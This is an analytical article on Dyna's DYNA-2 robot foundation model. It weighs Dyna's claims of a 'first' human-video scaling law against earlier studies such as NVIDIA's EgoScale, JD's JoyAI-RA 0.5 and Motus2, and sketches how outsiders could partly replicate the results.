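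*EgoScale* is much harder to exclude. NVIDIA pretrained a VLA on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person human video, with estimated hand movements as labels. The error on unseen human video followed

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln *D*,

with an R² of 0.9983 over five points. Dyna's fit to its human-video error has an R² of 0.919 over four.

NVIDIA's paper defines *D* as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula works if *D* is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the tested range, about 37%.

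NVIDIA reported a scaling law in robotics before Dyna did, on any ordinary reading of the term. Dyna may have meant the word "true" to rule out results like NVIDIA's, but it doesn't explain in its release what makes a scaling law true.

### Carrying over to robots

Dyna also claims the "first human-to-robot scaling law", but *EgoScale* again came earlier. NVIDIA post-trained each of its models on robot demonstrations and tested them on a robot with five-fingered hands. The average completion score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000.

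Dyna has a stronger case for gmagazine's narrower claim that DYNA-2 is the first model whose scaling law transfers "zero-shot to robot data never seen in pre-training". NVIDIA's scaling experiment measured prediction error only on human video, and NVIDIA ran its robot tests after training on robot data. Dyna measured prediction error on robot recordings before training its models on any.

That result is more surprising given earlier work at Physical Intelligence. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) found that a VLA benefits from human video only after it has trained on enough robot data, but DYNA-2 benefited without any robot data in pretraining. Both findings could be right, because DYNA-2 starts from a video generator and trains on far more human video. NVIDIA's VLA also gained from human video without pretraining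 on robot data, so the amount of video may matter more than the type of model.

### At a million hours

Dyna was not the first to assemble a million hours of human video. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) introduced a dataset of that size in May. It mixes first-person and third-person footage, much of it from the web, so it contains less than a million hours of the kind of video Dyna used. Deng and Zhou trained on only 1,000 hours of it.

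Other robot developers had trained on large, though somewhat smaller, datasets. *Being-H0.7* (2026), a world-action model from May, used 200,000 hours of human video, according to Dong and colleagues. Generalist AI trained GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0, on 500,000 hours.

Rhoda AI, which builds robot policies from web video, may be an exception. The podcast robopapers, in *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*, describes its base model as trained on "hundreds of years" of footage. Two hundred years is about 1.75 million hours of continuous video, or nearly 1.2 million if Rhoda counts only 16 waking hours a day, as Dyna does. The release's broadest claim, "the first robot foundation model trained on over 1 million hours of data", may therefore be wrong. The claim limited to egocentric human video is safer, because most web video isn't filmed from the point of view of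 someone working with their hands.

### Do other groups see the same pattern?

Every group that has varied the amount of human video reports better results with more of it. *Motus2* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on stereo video, in which two cameras capture depth. Its prediction error on unseen human video fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of hours:

*L* = 0.101 − 0.005 × ln *D*.

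That is a fall of about 18% between 2,000 and 20,000 hours.

Dyna fitted a power law, while NVIDIA and the Motus2 team fitted straight lines, but the two kinds of fit barely differ here. A power law multiplies the error by *k*^−α when the data grows *k* times, and for small α this is close to 1 − α ln *k*, a straight line in ln *k*. With Dyna's exponent for human video (0.0184) and a thousandfold increase in data, the power law gives 0.881 and the straight line gives 0.873, a difference too small to detect from four measurements.

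The difference matters for forecasts because NVIDIA's line would reach zero error at roughly 3 million hours, so it must flatten before then. Dyna's planned 10 million hours would go well past that point.

#### Overfitting with little data

Three other groups saw their smaller models overfit. NVIDIA's overfitted at 1,000 and 2,000 hours of data, and JD's, in *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), overfitted at about 2,000 hours. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), trained on recordings from handheld grippers, overfitted at 2,500 and 5,000 hours.

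This makes it more likely that Dyna's smaller models overfitted too, which would help explain why their error on robots barely changed between 1,000 and 10,000 hours. Overfitting doesn't explain everything, though, because NVIDIA's 10,000-hour model showed no sign of it.

NVIDIA and the Motus2 team reduced the effect by using each model's best score during training instead of its last. They also averaged several predicted movements before comparing them with the recording, which lowers the error without improving the policy. In the earlier example of a policy that picks a towel's left or right corner at random, the average squared error is 18 for a single prediction but about 9.6 for the average of 16 predictions. The groups' errors therefore can't be compared directly, even though they all call the measure MSE.

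#### Larger gains from less video

On physical robots, NVIDIA's score rose by about 9 points for each doubling of human video, and JD's by about 11 on familiar tasks. Dyna's rose by only about 3. Dyna tested larger datasets, where gains might be smaller, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because its score rose by only 8 points in total between 1,000 and 10,000 hours.

Dyna's tasks may have been harder, or its scoring stricter. The three companies also used different robots and different amounts of robot data. Even so, the comparison gives reason to doubt that the model trained on the most video necessarily benefits most from it.

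#### JD's two experiments

topicqueue described JD's results as one experiment running from 5,300 to 53,000 hours. There were two.

In one study, JD pretrained its policy on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its own collection of about 20,000 hours. It used no other data at that stage and then gave every model the same robot training. The average score on eight pick-and-place tasks rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in familiar conditions, and from 37.6 to 60.2 in unfamiliar ones.

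In the other, JD used its full 53,000 hours, most of them from existing datasets. It kept the robot data fixed and changed only the amount of human video used to train the part of the model that predicts how a scene will change:

| Hours of human video | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,300 | 83.1 | 56.9 |
| About 13,000 | 89.4 | 67.7 |
| About 53,000 | 97.5 | 72.4 |

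Scores in unfamiliar conditions rose by about 8 points per doubling at first and then by only about 2, which suggests a plateau, although JD concluded that there was no sign of one. Scores on the familiar tasks can't rise much further either, because the maximum is 100.

JD's work supports Dyna's finding that video without action labels helps a robot cope with change. When JD replaced the part of its model trained on such video with an off-the-shelf substitute, the average score in unfamiliar conditions fell from 75.5 to 46.8. Performance in familiar conditions was much less affected.

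#### A limit on what video teaches about objects

The strongest evidence for a plateau comes from Dong and colleagues, who scored hands and objects separately for models trained on 300 to 30,000 hours of video. A score of 1 would mean that the predicted outlines matched the real ones perfectly. To separate the problem of predicting objects from that of predicting hands, the group gave some models a drawing of the person's moving skeleton, so those models did not have to work out where the hands would be.

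With that help, the object score approached a limit of about 0.57, compared with 0.80 for hands. The model had already reached 93% of the object limit at 30,000 hours. Making the model four times as large raised the limit by only 0.034.

Changing the training method also helped. The researchers added extra noise around moving objects so the model couldn't simply copy their appearance from the surrounding picture. This raised the object score at 30,000 hours from 0.527 to 0.546, more than half the gain from the last tenfold increase in video.

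The models with less data also trained for less time, and the limit may not apply to a robot policy such as DYNA-2. But Dyna has published no comparable measurement for objects.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Training data | Range tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* | Demonstrations for robots | Over 40,000 demonstrations in all | Power law in the number of environments and objects |
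| Generalist AI, GEN-0 | Wearable devices and robots | Up to 270,000 hours | Power law for action error; higher success on robots |
| Kareer and colleagues | Human video and robot data | Different amounts of robot pretraining | Human video helps only after enough robot data |
| *EgoScale* | Labelled human video | 1,000–20,000 hours | Log-linear law; robot score from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| Deng and Zhou | Human video or robot data | 1,000 hours against 100 | Roughly equal prediction error |
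| *Motus2* | Stereo human video | 2,000–20,000 hours | Log-linear law; error down about 18% |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Handheld grippers | 2,500–20,000 hours | Lower action error with more data |
| *JoyAI-RA 0.5*, policy | Human video | 2,000–20,000 hours | Score in unfamiliar conditions from 37.6 to 60.2 |
| *JoyAI-RA 0.5*, scene prediction | Human video plus fixed robot data | 5,300–53,000 hours | Score in unfamiliar conditions from 56.9 to 72.4 |
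| Dong and colleagues | Human video | 300–30,000 hours | Hands near their limit; objects far below |
| DYNA-2 (gmagazine) | Human video | 1,000–1,000,000 hours | Error on robot recordings down 35%; robot score from 20% to 53% |

Dyna's range is by far the widest, covering a thousandfold increase, while the next widest covers a hundredfold. Both gmagazine and topicqueue give Dyna's range as four orders of magnitude, but a thousandfold increase is three. Most of the human-video studies stop at around 10,000 to 50,000 hours, where Dyna's error on robots began to fall quickly, so they neither confirm nor contradict Dyna's results beyond that point.

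### Would another kind of data work better?

#### Handheld grippers

Xiaomi's data comes from people who work with a pair of handheld grippers based on the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). Each gripper records how far its jaws are open, so software doesn't have to infer whether fingers hidden behind a bottle are holding it. The device also resembles a robot's gripper, which narrows the gap between the human's body and the robot's. The drawback is that workers can't easily do a normal job while holding grippers, whereas they can wear a head camera through a normal shift.

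*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* had over 100,000 hours of these recordings, but Xiaomi used only about 20,000 in its scaling experiment because of the cost. After fine-tuning on an average of under 10 hours of data per task, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts at four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA. But Xiaomi had first post-trained it on about 10,000 hours of other data, including more than 7,200 hours from its own robots. Dyna used at most 140 hours of robot data for its 14-task test.

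Generalist, which uses data from wearable devices, says GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on average with one hour of robot data per task, according to The Robot Report. Dyna's robots averaged 53% with up to 10 hours per task. Each company chose its own tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that wearable pincers are better than head cameras, but it gives Dyna little support for the idea that plain video is the better source.

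Human video could still be better value. In the test by Deng and Zhou, 1,000 hours of human video was about as useful as 100 hours of robot data, so video is the better buy whenever an hour of robot data costs more than ten times as much as an hour of video. Nobody has published a similar comparison between video and handheld grippers, which a company in Dyna's position would want most.

The choice of supplier may matter as much as the type of data. Generalist AI trained models on eight datasets that different partners collected in different ways. On dexterous tasks, the error was about 5% higher with the worst dataset than with the best. By Dyna's formula, ten times as much human video reduces the error on human video by only 4%. The two errors aren't on the same scale, and Generalist's datasets may have differed in size. Still, a company might do better to compare suppliers before it buys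 ten times as much footage.

#### Reinforcement learning in simulation

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder argues that no amount of imitation will be enough. He bases this on the history of language models, which first learned to imitate text and then improved through reinforcement learning.

He says imitation has two weaknesses. It rewards a confident guess even when the model lacks the information to answer. It also shows the model only what happened, so the model can treat a coincidence as a cause. Reinforcement learning corrects both, because a model that acts on something false tends to fail.

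Robot developers can already correct a robot's mistakes by having a person take over and adding the correction to the training data, but Vedder thinks it is impractical to do this for every new task. He expects the winning method to be letting the robot practise in a conventional physics simulation built from a real setting before it returns to the real world.

His proposal would mostly add to Dyna's approach rather than replace it, since he also wants large-scale imitation first. He notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on first-person human video and teleoperation data, can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

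Towels are a difficult case for his plan. In August 2026, topicqueue reported on GAUGE, a test that compared three physics simulators with measurements of real objects. Fast-moving cloth was among the things the simulators got most wrong. A robot that practises on simulated towels could learn to exploit folds that real towels don't make.

Reinforcement learning on real robots avoids this problem, but it is slower. JD combined quick practice on a specific task, during which people stepped in to help, with occasional updates to the whole model. On one task, picking up and placing a computer mouse, its robot reached 100% success within a few training episodes when the mouse was in familiar positions. Dyna used reinforcement learning for DYNA-1, so it could presumably do the same with DYNA-2.

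### What outsiders can check

Outsiders didn't have DYNA-2's weights, code or data at its launch, so they had to rely on tests that Dyna designed, ran and scored itself, as topicqueue pointed out. Generalist kept its models private too, but in its robot tests of GEN-0, evaluators compared models without knowing which was which. Xiaomi, by contrast, released its model's weights and the code to run, post-train and evaluate it.

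Another case in topicqueue shows why this matters. An outside group rebuilt LeWorldModel, a model used for planning, for about $25 and found that the paper and the released code specified different test settings. Measuring the effect required the developers' own weights, which scored 14% with one set of settings and 84% with the other.

Outsiders can follow up on Dyna's work mainly through the public xdof ABC dataset, the source of 27 of Dyna's 39 prediction tasks. They can't run Dyna's model, but they can test a different one on the same recordings.

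### How a partial replication could work

An outside team would need human video, a video generator and a way to label hand movements, all of which are available. JD got about 33,000 of its 53,000 hours from outside sources, including public datasets such as Ego4D and EgoDex. It also names the tools it used to estimate hand positions and camera movement.

The team could train models on 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 hours, each starting from a general video generator. It would then convert the ABC recordings into wrist movements and a grasp signal, and measure how well each model predicts them. Dyna's exact settings aren't public, so the team should compare the percentage fall in error instead of the error itself.

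The 10,000-hour model would be the most informative, because Dyna measured only a 3% fall in robot error by that point, while its formula predicts 15% there and 22% by 30,000 hours. Two or three training runs at each dataset size would show whether the small early fall is real or an accident of one run.

A cheaper experiment would test Dyna's claim about video prediction. The outside team could train two models on the same 1,000 hours of labelled video, one to predict both video and actions and the other to predict only actions. Dyna's joint models did better on all 39 tasks, so the outside team's joint model should do better on nearly all of the 27 public tasks. If it did better on only 14, the effect would either depend on details of Dyna's method or be much weaker than reported.

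Generalist AI found that models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept learning. A team using a small model might therefore see a plateau caused by the model's size rather than by the limits of human video.

The cost would depend mostly on how long each model trains. For its 20,000-hour run, NVIDIA used 256 of its GB200 chips and about 820 million training examples. Robocurve's *dreamzero-yam-molmoact2*, a public version of DreamZero fine-tuned on the type of arms Dyna used, took only eight chips and 380,000 examples.

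Because robocurve's model was trained on robot data, it can't be the starting point for a test of zero-shot transfer, but it would be a useful comparison. If a model trained on these arms has nearly the same error as one trained only on human video, then human video was enough for the second model to learn most of what this test can measure.

None of this would check the million-hour result, the lockbox test or the 87% quality pass rate. Dyna could help others check the million-hour result without releasing its model by publishing the movements that its four models predicted for the 27 public tasks. Anyone could then compare these predictions with the recordings and calculate the errors.
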